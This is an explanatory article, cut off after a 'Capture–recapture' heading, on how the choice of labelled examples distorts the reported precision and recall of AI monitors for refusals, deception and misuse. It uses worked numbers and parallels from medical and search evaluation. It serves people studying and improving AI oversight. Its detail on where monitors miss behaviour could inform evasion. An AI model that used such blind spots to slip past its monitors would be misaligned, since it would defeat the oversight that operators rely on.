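# How the choice of labelled examples distorts the reported accuracy of AI monitors

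## What a monitor's precision and recall refer to

A monitor is a classifier, probe or prompted language model that scores what an AI model reads or writes and flags anything that scores above a threshold. AI companies and researchers use monitors to look for refusals, deception and misuse in far more conversations than people could read. They usually measure how good a monitor is by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that contain the behaviour. Recall is the share of conversations containing the behaviour that the monitor flags.

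To compute precision or recall, somebody has to label conversations as containing the behaviour or not. The labelled examples used in the calculation, called the label set, are hardly ever a random sample of the traffic. Most of these behaviours are rare and labels are expensive, so teams label where they expect to find something. The precision and recall they compute hold for the label set, and whether they also hold for the traffic depends on how the team chose the examples.

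### Monitors, thresholds and the four outcomes

Refusals are the simplest behaviour to look for, because a declined request is visible in the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters that screen conversations with the chatbot Claude, found that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38% in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. Deception is harder to detect, because the monitor has to compare what the model told the user with what it did or reasoned. The deception monitor in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reads the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. To detect misuse, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations at every token and scores how likely it is that the user is seeking,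 or the model is giving, help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has already added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all external traffic in which that model uses tools.

All of these monitors produce a score and then a decision. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally describes a monitor that gives a suspicion score at each step of a transcript and raises a flag at the first step where the score reaches a threshold. The operator picks the threshold. A lower one catches more misuse but also sends more harmless conversations to reviewers, so precision and recall always refer to a monitor at a particular threshold.

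Comparing the flag with the truth gives four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a flagged conversation that contains the behaviour, and a false positive (FP) is a flagged one that does not. A false negative (FN) is a conversation that contains the behaviour and escaped the flag. A true negative (TN) is harmless and unflagged. In these terms:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
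- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags

Published work uses several names for the same measures. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, reports a miss rate, which is one minus recall, and a false alarm rate, which is the false positive rate. Other work calls recall the true positive rate, detection rate or sensitivity, and calls precision the positive predictive value.

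A false positive rate of 1% means that the monitor flags one in a hundred harmless conversations. If the behaviour is rare, nearly all of the monitor's flags may still be wrong. Psychologists call confusing the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980. The base rate is the share of the target traffic that truly contains the behaviour, and the target traffic is the full set of conversations that the accuracy claim covers.

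### A running example

In this example, a misuse monitor scores target traffic of 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are misuse, a base rate of 0.1%. The table sorts the conversations into four bands by monitor score. The threshold lies between bands B and C.

| Score band | Flagged | Conversations | Misuse | Harmless | Misuse share of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (highest scores) | yes | 800 | 480 | 320 | 60% |
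| B (just above the threshold) | yes | 2,200 | 120 | 2,080 | 5.5% |
| C (just below the threshold) | no | 7,000 | 140 | 6,860 | 2% |
| D (lowest scores) | no | 990,000 | 260 | 989,740 | 0.03% |
| All traffic | | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |

The monitor flags 3,000 conversations, and 600 of them are misuse, so precision is 20%. It catches 600 of the 1,000 misuse conversations, so recall is 60%. It also flags 2,400 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 0.24%. Only about one in 3,800 conversations in band D is misuse, but the band is so large that it holds more than a quarter of all the misuse.

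In practice, a tester knows only the scores and the size of each band, and has to label examples to fill in the misuse column.

### Why random labelling is expensive

The most straightforward way to fill in the column would be to label a random sample of the million conversations, but 1,000 labels would be too few to estimate recall. At this base rate, a sample of that size contains one misuse conversation on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

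Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) show in *Needle in a Haystack* that the number of random labels needed to estimate recall with a given certainty grows in proportion to 1/b, where *b* is the base rate. With *n* random labels and recall *r*, the variance of the estimate is roughly r(1−r) / (n·b). Estimating the running monitor's recall with a standard error of five percentage points therefore takes 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.05² × 0.001) = 96,000 random labels. About 96 of the labelled conversations will be misuse, and only those help to estimate recall. At five minutes a conversation, the reading would take 8,000 hours. Some behaviours are rarer still. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found hateful threats in 0.017% of sampled prompts.

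Accuracy in the everyday sense is the share of all conversations that the monitor classifies correctly. It is easy to estimate from a random sample but nearly useless here, because the monitor classifies about 99.7% of the traffic correctly, and one that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% correctly.

Estimating precision takes far fewer labels than estimating recall. The tester already knows which 3,000 conversations the monitor flagged, and labelling a random 64 of them is enough for a standard error of five points. A sample that small isn't enough for recall, because the 400 missed conversations are scattered among 997,000 unflagged ones. Most of the odd label sets in use arise because teams can get good labels for the flagged conversations but look for a method that takes less work for the unflagged ones.

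### How the class mix moves precision

One cheap alternative is to collect misuse examples and harmless examples separately and test the monitor on both. To see what this does to precision, write *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate, and let the traffic hold *N* conversations. Then b·N conversations contain the behaviour, and the monitor flags r·b·N of them. The remaining (1−b)·N are harmless, and the monitor flags f·(1−b)·N of those. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and *N* cancels:

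precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1−b))

In the running example, the numerator is 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 and false flags add 0.0024 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0024 to the denominator, so precision is 0.0006 / 0.0030 = 20%, as in the table. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) derive the same expression from Bayes' theorem in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*. They stress that the base rate affects precision but not recall or the false positive rate, provided that the examples within each class stay the same.

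If the same monitor runs at the same threshold on a test set of 500 misuse and 500 harmless conversations, each drawn at random within its class, it flags about 300 of the misuse conversations and about 1.2 of the harmless ones. Recall is still 60% and the false positive rate is still 0.24%, but precision is now 300 / 301.2, or about 99.6%.

Both calculations are correct. The monitor's precision is 99.6% when half of the conversations are misuse, but it falls steeply as misuse becomes rarer. The same monitor would have a precision of about 97% at a base rate of 10%, 72% at 1%, 20% at 0.1% and 2.4% at 0.01%.

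There are decent reasons to build a test set in which the rare class is overrepresented. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, built one that was half manipulative and half clean, with 400 prompts for each of ten kinds of hidden manipulation, because natural prompts lack reliable labels and do not cover all ten kinds. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes a more casual method, in which a tester keeps every available example of the rare class and discards some of the common one. Precision measured on such a set can mislead if it is reported without the class mix. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect fabricated citations, converts its results to realistic base rates. If 2% of citations are fabricated, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, which means about 24 of every 25 flags are false alarms.

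It helps to rewrite the formula in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × b / (1 − b)

Precision depends on the monitor only through the ratio r/f, which is about 250 in the running example, and otherwise depends on the traffic. So if one monitor has higher precision than another at one base rate, it has higher precision at every base rate. This supports *HALLMARK*'s remark that a ranking of tools carries over from a benchmark to deployment.

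The remark does not apply to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which many papers use to rank monitors by a single number. Brabec and colleagues show that the order of two classifiers on F1 can reverse when only the base rate changes. The same reversal occurs in the running example. Suppose the operator considers a stricter threshold that flags only band A, with a recall of 48% and a precision of 60% on the real traffic. The original threshold has the higher F1 on the balanced test set, 0.75 against 0.65, but the lower F1 on the real traffic, 0.30 against 0.53. An operator who tuned the threshold for F1 on the balanced set would therefore keep the original, which is worse by that measure on the real traffic.

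Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out for this reason and report recall at a false positive rate below 10%. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for deception and sabotage, compares monitors at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures don't depend on the class mix, but a false positive rate that sounds low can still be far too high when the behaviour is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, even a monitor with perfect recall has a precision of only about 9% if its false positive rate is 1%, and about 1% if the rate is 10%.

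The formula also needs a good estimate of *f*, and a balanced set is a poor source of one. With an expected 1.2 false positives among 500 harmless conversations, there is a 30% chance of seeing none, in which case the calculated precision is 100% for any base rate. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, guards against this by computing precision from the lower confidence limit of recall and the upper limit of the false positive rate. If a monitor raises no false flags among 500 harmless conversations, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.76% (the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval). With a recall of 60% and a base rate of 0.1%, its precision could then be as low as 7%. Brabec and colleagues conclude, against common advice, that a test set does not have to copy the real class mix as long as it contains enough of each class to measure *r* and *f* well. The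 formula then gives the precision for any base rate. For the monitor in this example, that would take roughly 40,000 harmless conversations, which would yield about 100 false flags.

### How the choice within a class moves recall as well

The analysis so far assumes that the misuse examples were drawn at random from all misuse, and the harmless examples at random from everything harmless. Without that assumption, *r* and *f* also change with the choice of examples, so the formula's inputs are unreliable.

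Suppose the tester never finds the 260 misuse conversations in band D, because they look like ordinary traffic, and draws misuse examples only from bands A to C. Measured recall becomes 600/740, or 81%, with no change to the monitor. Or suppose the tester wants challenging harmless examples and draws them from the 9,260 harmless conversations in the same three bands. The false positive rate becomes 2,400/9,260, or 26%, about a hundred times the true value. Combining that rate with the correct recall and base rate gives a precision of 0.2%, when the true precision is 20%. Easy misuse examples make the monitor look better than it is, and hard harmless examples make it look worse. If a label set has both, the reported accuracy may be too high, too low or about right.

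Alfano and colleagues built a cyber-misuse probe whose results on different test sets show how large the effect is in practice. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign validation transcripts and then kept them fixed. The probe flagged 5.44% of the benign transcripts in the main test set, where 45% of transcripts contain harm, but only 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions from another source. Its recall was 93.1% on harmful passages in the main test set and 78.7% on 1,000 single requests about known attack techniques. Part of the gap in recall may come from the unit of counting, since detecting a passage inside a long transcript is a different task from detecting a stand-alone request. A definition of the target traffic therefore needs to specify the unit being counted as well as which traffic is included.

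These differences also affect precision. With 78.7% recall and a base rate of 0.1%, the probe's 5.73% false positive rate on the 750 benign cybersecurity requests that accompanied the harmful ones implies a precision of 1.4%. The 0.56% rate from the coding sessions implies a precision of 12%. The comparison is rough because it mixes single requests with whole sessions, but the choice of harmless examples alone changes the precision ninefold.

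In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem when they fixed the recall of their lie detectors in advance and let the false positive rate vary. When a detector's training data differed from the data it had to score, the false positive rate could rise to levels they call impractical.

A reader can sometimes catch a mismatch from the published figures alone. OpenAI estimated 81% precision and 84% recall for its GPT-5 deception monitor on an internal dataset, and did not state what share of that dataset was deceptive. If half of it was, the two figures imply a false positive rate of about 20%. But in conversations representative of production, the monitor flagged only 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking, counting both correct and false flags, so its false positive rate there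 cannot be much above 5%. Either far less than half of the dataset was deceptive, or its honest conversations were much more likely to be wrongly flagged than ordinary ones. The 81% could still be about right for production if the dataset resembled it, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it did.

### Selection probability

Both effects, the class mix and the choice within a class, depend on each conversation's selection probability, which is the chance it had of entering the label set. In the balanced test set, this probability was 500 in 1,000, or one half, for a misuse conversation and 500 in 999,000, or about one in 2,000, for a harmless one. The first probability is 999 times the second, and by the odds formula this factor accounts for the entire difference between 20% and 99.6% precision. If selection probabilities also vary with the monitor's score within a class, recall shifts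 as well.

What a tester can repair afterwards depends on whether the selection probabilities are known, unknown but positive, or zero.

Selection probabilities are known when the tester set them and kept a record. For example, a tester might label every conversation in band A, one in ten in band B and one in a thousand in lower bands. Each labelled conversation is then weighted by one divided by its selection probability, which is the number of conversations it stands for. With enough labels, the weighted counts give, on average, the precision and recall of the full traffic. Weighting makes these estimates less certain, because a few labels with very large weights can dominate the result. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same certainty, may be a small fraction of the number collected. Selection probabilities can also be known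 when a scheme mixes several selection rules. Markov and colleagues sent prompts to labellers partly at random, partly because the model's score was high and partly because the model was uncertain. Each prompt's selection probability under such a scheme can be computed if somebody recorded the rules in force at the time.

When people or circumstances determine which examples are selected, the selection probabilities are positive but unknown. For example, any user might report any conversation, but nobody knows how much more likely users are to report a blatant case than a subtle one. Weights still exist in principle, but the tester has to estimate them from whatever is on record about the conversations, and the corrected precision and recall are only as good as that estimate.

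A coverage gap is a part of the target traffic that had no chance of being labelled. Weighting cannot correct for it, because the gap contains no labelled examples to weight. Marchant and Rubinstein state the formal condition that every item contributing to a measure must have some chance of being sampled. Precision depends only on flagged conversations, so a tester who labels only those can still measure it correctly. Recall also depends on the misuse that the monitor missed, and here the same tester has a coverage gap of 997,000 unflagged conversations containing 400 cases of misuse. To measure recall, the tester must either make an assumption about what the gap contains or run a random audit, which means labelling a random sample of all traffic, or of unflagged traffic, that the team kept out of training and tuning.

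## Labels chosen by the monitor's own score

The monitor has already scored every conversation before labelling starts, and its scores are the easiest way to find likely misuse. Teams with a small labelling budget therefore tend to label the flagged conversations, the ones with the highest scores, or the ones the monitor classified with the least confidence. Each of these methods finds much more misuse per hour of reading than random sampling does. But a conversation's chance of being labelled then depends on the score that the labels are meant to test, and each method distorts precision and recall differently.

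### Reviewing mainly what was flagged

Operators have to read flagged conversations anyway to decide what to do about them. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a monitor that OpenAI ran for five months over tens of millions of internal coding sessions. Safety and security staff reviewed the conversations that triggered moderate-severity alerts, about 1,000 in all, many of them from internal red-teaming. Such a review can show how many alerts were justified, but not how many of the other sessions should have triggered one.

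A tester who also wants to measure recall might label some unflagged conversations. Suppose the tester of the running monitor labels all 3,000 flagged conversations and 1,000 random unflagged ones. The flagged conversations include 600 cases of misuse. The unflagged sample contains 0.4 on average, because the 400 missed cases are spread over 997,000 conversations. If the tester pools all 4,000 labels without weighting them, the expected recall is 600/600.4, or 99.9%, when the true figure is 60%. Two times out of three, the unflagged sample contains no misuse and measured recall is exactly 100%. The measured false positive rate is 71% instead of 0.24%, because the label set omits nearly all of the harmless conversations that the monitor correctly left unflagged. Measured precision is 20%, which is correct.

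Labelling more unflagged conversations hardly helps if the tester still pools them with the flagged ones. Measured recall is still 99.3% with 10,000 unflagged labels and 94% with 100,000. Pooling gives every label equal weight, but with 1,000 unflagged labels, each one represents 997 conversations, while each flagged label represents only one.

*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) tests a rule for flagging speech-recognition transcripts that contain invented text. For one recogniser, a language model judged all 116 transcripts that the rule had flagged and 700 that it had not. It found eight hallucinations among the flagged transcripts and two among the unflagged ones, so recall within the label set, which the paper calls in-sample recall, was 8 out of 10. The paper gives a separate, reweighted estimate for the whole population. For a second recogniser, in-sample recall was 1 out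 of 1, although only one of the rule's 185 flags was correct.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) shows how much a review of only flagged cases can miss. It compares an automated judge with human reviewers on AI agents that carry out transactions in production. The judge caught roughly 18% of the problem patterns that people confirmed, a figure the paper treats as an order of magnitude because its batches count different units. In one batch the judge caught none of 23 confirmed defects, so a team that read only the judge's flags would have missed them all.

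### Verification bias

Medicine has the same problem. A cheap test screens many patients, and usually only those who test positive have the expensive or invasive procedure that settles the diagnosis. Verification bias is the error that results when researchers compute the test's accuracy from only the patients who had the procedure. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* also lists the names referral bias, ascertainment bias and work-up bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, where doctors recommend a biopsy only if the result exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml.

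In *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Arifin and Yusof (2022) work through data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them went on to coronary angiography, the invasive test for coronary artery disease.

| Scan result | Checked, diseased | Checked, healthy | Not checked | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
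| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among the checked patients, the scan's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is 195/200, or 97.5%. Its specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, is 39/271, or 14.4%. The standard correction, devised by Begg and Greenes, lowers sensitivity to 81.9% and raises specificity to 59.2%. Precision stays at 45.7%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* likewise gives the general rule that sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low when only positives get the definitive check.

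The size of the error in recall depends on two selection rates. Let *a* be the share of caught cases that receive a label and *u* the share of missed cases that do. With enough labels,

measured recall / (1 − measured recall) = (a / u) × recall / (1 − recall)

In the running example with 1,000 unflagged labels, a/u is 997. The true recall odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and multiplying them by a/u gives measured odds of about 1,500 to 1, which is the 99.9% recall found above. In the heart data, doctors checked 30% of the positives but only 3.5% of the negatives. If those rates hold for diseased patients too, a/u is 8.6, which raises recall from a true 81.9% to a measured 97.5%.

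Precision survives because it involves only flagged conversations. Let *c* be the share of false flags that receive a label:

measured precision = a·TP / (a·TP + c·FP)

If the decision to label depends only on whether the monitor raised a flag, true and false flags are equally likely to be labelled. Then *a* equals *c*, the two cancel, and the measured precision is correct on average. This holds whether the tester labels all the flags or a random tenth of them.

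The condition is easy to break. Suppose reviewers skim the flags and label every case of misuse, but skip half of the false alarms because they look dull. The label set then has 600 true flags and 1,200 false ones, and precision comes out at 33% instead of 20%. In a medical example from Arifin and Yusof's tutorial, the precision estimate rises from 45.7% to 65.5% when the method lets a doctor's decision to order the angiography depend on the disease itself, and not just on the scan. The data in the table can't show which assumption is right. A monitoring team can avoid this problem by choosing at random which flags to label.

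Researchers have often overlooked the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, and that in an earlier review, 26% of 145 investigations had it without their authors recognising it.

### Labelling the highest scores

A reviewer who labels a queue from the highest score down until time runs out breaks the condition for correct precision, even if they skip nothing before they stop. Misuse is more common at the top of the queue, so true flags are more likely than false ones to get a label. The table shows the expected results when a tester labels the running example in this order.

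| Conversations labelled | Precision in the label set | Recall in the label set |
|---|---|---|
| 800 (band A) | 60% | 100% |
| 3,000 (bands A and B) | 20% | 100% |
| 10,000 (bands A to C) | 20% | 81% |
| 1,000,000 (all traffic) | 20% | 60% |

Estimated precision is too high until the labels extend down to the threshold, and estimated recall is too high until they extend to the bottom of band D. The 60% in the top row is the correct precision for the stricter threshold considered earlier, which flags only band A, but it is wrong for the monitor that actually runs. If the tester had labelled 800 of the 3,000 flags at random, the precision estimate would have centred on 20%, with a standard error of a little over one percentage point.

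### Labelling where the monitor is least certain

Active learning methods choose which examples to label next so that a classifier improves as much as possible per label. The most common version, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples whose scores lie closest to the decision threshold. Labels on these examples are more useful for training than labels on obvious cases, which mostly confirm what the classifier already does. However, using the same labels to measure accuracy distorts the result.

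In the running example, uncertainty sampling selects conversations from bands B and C. Suppose the tester labels 500 random conversations from each. The B labels contain about 27 cases of misuse, all flagged, and the C labels contain 10, all missed. Measured precision is 27/500, or about 5.5%, because the label set has none of the clear hits in band A. Measured recall is 27/37, or 73%. The monitor therefore appears to raise nearly four times as many flags per true hit as it really does, and to miss a smaller share of misuse.

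The understated precision is typical of uncertainty sampling, but the overstated recall depends on how the tester divided the labels. The tester labelled equal numbers from bands B and C, so a conversation in B was about three times as likely to be labelled as one in C. If the tester had labelled one in ten from each of these two bands instead, the expected counts would be 12 caught and 14 missed, and recall would come out at 46%, which is too low. Leaving out band A removes 480 caught cases, which lowers recall, and leaving out band D removes 260 missed ones, which raises it.

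Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, isolated the effect in a simulation. The data had two equally common classes, each a bell curve on a single axis, centred at −1.5 and 1.5. The best possible classifier puts the boundary at zero and is right about 93% of the time. They drew 30 labels from two narrow clusters at an adjustable distance from the boundary and estimated accuracy by cross-validation, in which a classifier trains on part of the labels and predicts the rest. They repeated this 50 times at each distance and compared the estimates with the classifier's true accuracy. Labels close to the boundary made the estimate much too low, and labels far away tended to make it too high. The same effect appears in the running monitor, which classifies 99.7% of all traffic correctly but only 52% of the 1,000 conversations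 from bands B and C.

Kottke and colleagues then tried five ways of estimating accuracy from 10, 30 or 50 labels, under one unbiased and two biased selection schemes, and found none reliable. Weighting each label by the inverse of its selection probability did not correct the estimate when the labels came from near the boundary. The simulation used very small label sets from one artificial dataset, and the same labels also had to train the classifier, so it doesn't rule out weighting in general. Some estimators do remove the bias of active selection when the selection probabilities are recorded. But the simulation does show that weighting helps little when a region has almost no labels.

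Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a current example of the practice at Google, where the ad-safety team trains models to recognise content such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large set of ads. The team then looks for pairs of very similar ads that the model labelled differently, and sends those to experts. It splits the experts' labels at random, using one part to train the next model and the other to evaluate it. The split keeps the model's training examples out of its test set, but both parts consist of borderline ads. In the paper's two experiments, about 40% of the labelled ads were positive, while fewer than 1% of ads in production are clickbait.

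Krause and Chang avoid precision and recall because even experts disagree about many ads. They instead report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. For the larger of their two models, kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task. But kappa also depends on which examples are labelled. Kappa between the running monitor and the truth is 0.30 on all traffic, but 0.03 on the 1,000 conversations from bands B and C. Krause and Chang's improvement is evidence about borderline ads, and kappa for ordinary ads could be quite different.

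### An early example from OpenAI

Markov and colleagues' 2022 content-moderation system is now dated, but they were unusually open about how they chose the labels. They scored a large random batch of production traffic with the latest model, then ran their three selection rules in parallel: random samples, random samples from those scoring above a threshold in some category, and the samples scoring closest to 0.5. They merged the results and reweighted them using metadata, with weights proportional to the square root of the sample count, to increase diversity. They also changed the mixture over time.

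The researchers used active selection because the content they were looking for was rare. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, for instance. To measure the benefit of active selection, they compared it with random sampling over three rounds, choosing about 2,000 of 500,000 samples each time.

| Label | Share of random samples | Share of actively selected samples |
|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% |
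| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% |

This was a large gain for training, and the models improved faster in every category. But accuracy measured on the selected samples would be hard to interpret. The odds of sexual content are about 23 times higher in them than in random traffic. This shift in class mix alone would raise a precision of 50% to 96%, by the odds formula. But the harmless samples are also harder to classify than usual, because many were selected for their high or uncertain model scores, and this lowers measured precision.

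A similar mixture for the running monitor might have 1,000 random conversations, 1,000 random flags, and the 1,000 conversations from bands B and C. Pooling these without weights gives a precision of 15% and a recall of 96%. The precision is close to the true value, but only because the errors happen to offset each other. The 1,000 random conversations would give unbiased estimates if the tester kept them separate, but they contain one case of misuse on average.

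Markov and colleagues kept the actively selected samples out of their evaluations. They compared the two selection strategies on the same validation set of about 5,500 samples from production traffic in every round. For the published comparison with Perspective API, a rival moderation service, they used public data because they could not release production traffic for privacy and legal reasons. Those scores therefore measure accuracy on web text, model-generated text and academic datasets. The validation set is closer to the target traffic, but if its samples were random, it would hold only about two examples of threatening hate, too few to compare models on. If the team had enriched it with rare content, any precision measured on it would overstate precision in production.

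The team also used the monitor's score to check its human labellers. For each category, auditors re-examined ten samples that labellers had marked as undesired and, to estimate the labellers' recall, ten that the monitor had scored above 50%. This audit left out any undesired sample that a labeller had marked as safe and the monitor had scored at 50% or below, so it probably overstated the labellers' recall.

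### Testing a new monitor on the old one's labels

Labels are expensive, so a team that replaces a monitor will often test the new one on examples that are already labelled. If the old monitor's scores determined which examples were labelled, the comparison favours the old monitor.

Suppose the team has labelled only the 3,000 conversations that the running monitor flagged. A new monitor also flags 3,000 conversations, half of them the same ones. It catches 500 of the 600 cases the running monitor caught, plus 250 of the 400 it missed. The new monitor's true precision is 750/3,000, or 25%, and its true recall is 75%, compared with 20% and 60% for the running monitor. But 1,500 of the new monitor's flags have no label. The team can leave those flags out of the calculation or count them as errors.

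| Method | Old monitor: precision | Old monitor: recall | New monitor: precision | New monitor: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 20% | 60% | 25% | 75% |
| Leave out unlabelled flags | 20% | 100% | 33% | 83% |
| Count unlabelled flags as errors | 20% | 100% | 17% | 83% |

Either way, the old monitor has perfect measured recall, because the record contains only misuse it found. The new monitor loses recall for the 100 old cases it misses, and the 250 new cases it finds don't count towards its recall. If unlabelled flags count as errors, its precision also looks worse. A team that relied on the bottom row would keep the weaker monitor.

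### Pooling bias in search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied this problem for decades. They cannot label every document for every query, and *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains that random sampling would not work either, because the expected number of relevant documents in a sample within a realistic budget is zero. Instead, they use pooling, in which people judge the combined top results of several search systems for each query. When researchers later score a system with these labels, they treat any document outside the pool as irrelevant. This puts a system at a disadvantage if it finds relevant documents that the contributing systems did not, an effect called pooling bias.

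*BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search models, measured the effect on a collection of COVID-19 research. It compared BM25, a classic method that matches keywords, with neural models such as ANCE, which match texts by learned representations of their meaning. Human judges had never seen 14.4% of ANCE's top-ten results, against 6.4% of BM25's. With the original labels, ANCE scored 0.654 and BM25 scored 0.656, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. The researchers then judged the 980 unjudged query–document pairs, without knowing which system had retrieved them. ANCE's score rose to 0.735, and BM25's rose only to 0.668. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) re-examined a collection of arguments on controversial topics, where more than half of every model's top-ten results had no judgement. Neural models of ANCE's type gained most once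 people supplied the missing judgements.

The bias can also scramble a ranking. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, took the systems from a 2019 competition and rebuilt the pool using only half of the traditional, non-neural ones. They compared the resulting ranking of the other systems with the ranking from the full pool, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On a measure that depends on the position of the first relevant result, tau was −0.19 for documents and 0.0 for passages. On a measure that uses all of the top ten results, it was 0.68 and 0.61. Pools built from half of the neural systems gave values between 0.84 and 0.88. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may be due to pool size, because only 11 traditional systems had entered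 each task, compared with many more neural ones.

However, there is good evidence that old labels can be used to evaluate newer systems fairly. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) tested three neural systems and two keyword baselines on TREC-8, a 1999 collection that predates neural search. Assessors judged 3,842 newly retrieved documents from these and some older systems, and found only 158 relevant. Adding the new judgments left the ranking of 134 systems almost unchanged, with a tau above 0.99. The neural systems were not at their best, since the researchers had not adapted them to the collection, and two of the three did worse than BM25.

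TREC-8 held up because its builders pooled the top 100 results per query from 71 different search runs, including some in which people refined the searches by hand. The hand-refined runs alone contributed 1,131 relevant documents, of which the later systems recovered fewer than 100. On average, assessors had judged about 0.3% of the documents for each query. The 3,000 flags in the running example are also 0.3% of the traffic, but they all come from a single monitor, so their labels are much closer to the narrow pools that Yilmaz and colleagues warn about than to TREC-8.

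The remedy is to label any result from a new system that nobody has labelled yet. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, tested this on 11 search systems and four datasets, with a language model as the judge. They removed the documents that only one family of systems had found, counted them as irrelevant, and checked how many pairs of systems swapped rank. The number ranged from none on one dataset to ten out of 55 pairs on another. Judging each new system's unique results removed all 19 errors. This took fairly few judgements, because the systems' results overlapped so much that pooling saved about two thirds of them.

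For the monitors above, this means labelling the new monitor's 1,500 unlabelled flags. Its measured precision is then 25%, which is correct. Known misuse cases rise from 600 to 850, so measured recall becomes 71% for the old monitor and 88% for the new one. The new monitor now correctly ranks above the old one, but both recall figures are still too high because they exclude the 150 misuse cases that neither monitor flagged.

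## Labels found with keywords, regular expressions or user reports

A tester can find misuse that the monitor scored low by searching the traffic without using the monitor's score. The easiest tool is a list of keywords or a regular expression, which is a search pattern that matches many variants of a phrase. The tester searches for, say, the names of hacking tools, labels the conversations that match, and uses them as the test set. User complaints also work, because each one points to a conversation that someone can label. Label sets built from such searches or complaints are called seeded. They leave out misuse that the search didn't match or that nobody reported.

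### Recall among the cases a pattern can match

Suppose a pattern matches 5,000 of the million conversations in the running example, and the tester labels all 5,000. They contain 400 cases of misuse, and the monitor flags 380 of these, so measured recall is 95%. True recall is still 60%, because the monitor flags only 220 of the 600 cases that the pattern does not match.

| Misuse cases | Monitor flags | Monitor misses | Total |
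|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matches | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Pattern does not match | 220 | 380 | 600 |
| All misuse | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The tester sees only the top row. The 95% is correct as the recall among misuse that contains the chosen words. To get from there to overall recall, let *s* be the share of all misuse that the pattern matches:

recall = s × (recall among matches) + (1 − s) × (recall among non-matches)

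In the example, overall recall is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.367 = 0.60. A tester cannot learn *s* or the recall among non-matches by labelling more matches. Even a tester who knew that *s* was 40% could conclude only that overall recall lies between 38%, if the monitor misses everything the pattern does not match, and 98%, if it catches all of it.

The two recall figures differ so much because the words that trigger the pattern also tend to raise the monitor's score. The pattern and the monitor both easily detect a user who names a well-known hacking tool, but both may miss one who describes the same attack in ordinary words.

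Measured precision can be higher or lower than the true figure, which is 20% in this example. If 1,200 of the monitor's 2,400 false flags match the pattern, precision in the label set is 380/1,580, or 24%. If 2,000 of them match, it is 380/2,380, or 16%.

The error in recall grows if the team also trained the monitor on labels from the same pattern. Every misuse example in the training data contains one of the seed words, so the monitor can do well by learning those words. For example, if retraining raises the number of matching cases it catches from 380 to 396 but lowers the number of other cases it catches from 220 to 120, measured recall rises to 99% while true recall falls to 52%. Testing on held-back seeded labels does not reveal the problem, because those examples contain the same words.

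The tester can partly check the pattern by labelling all 3,000 conversations that the monitor flagged. This finds the 220 cases of misuse that the pattern did not match and brings the known total to 620. The pattern therefore covers at most 400/620, or 65%, of all misuse. This upper bound is well above the true share of 40%, but it shows that the pattern is incomplete.

### Capture–recapture

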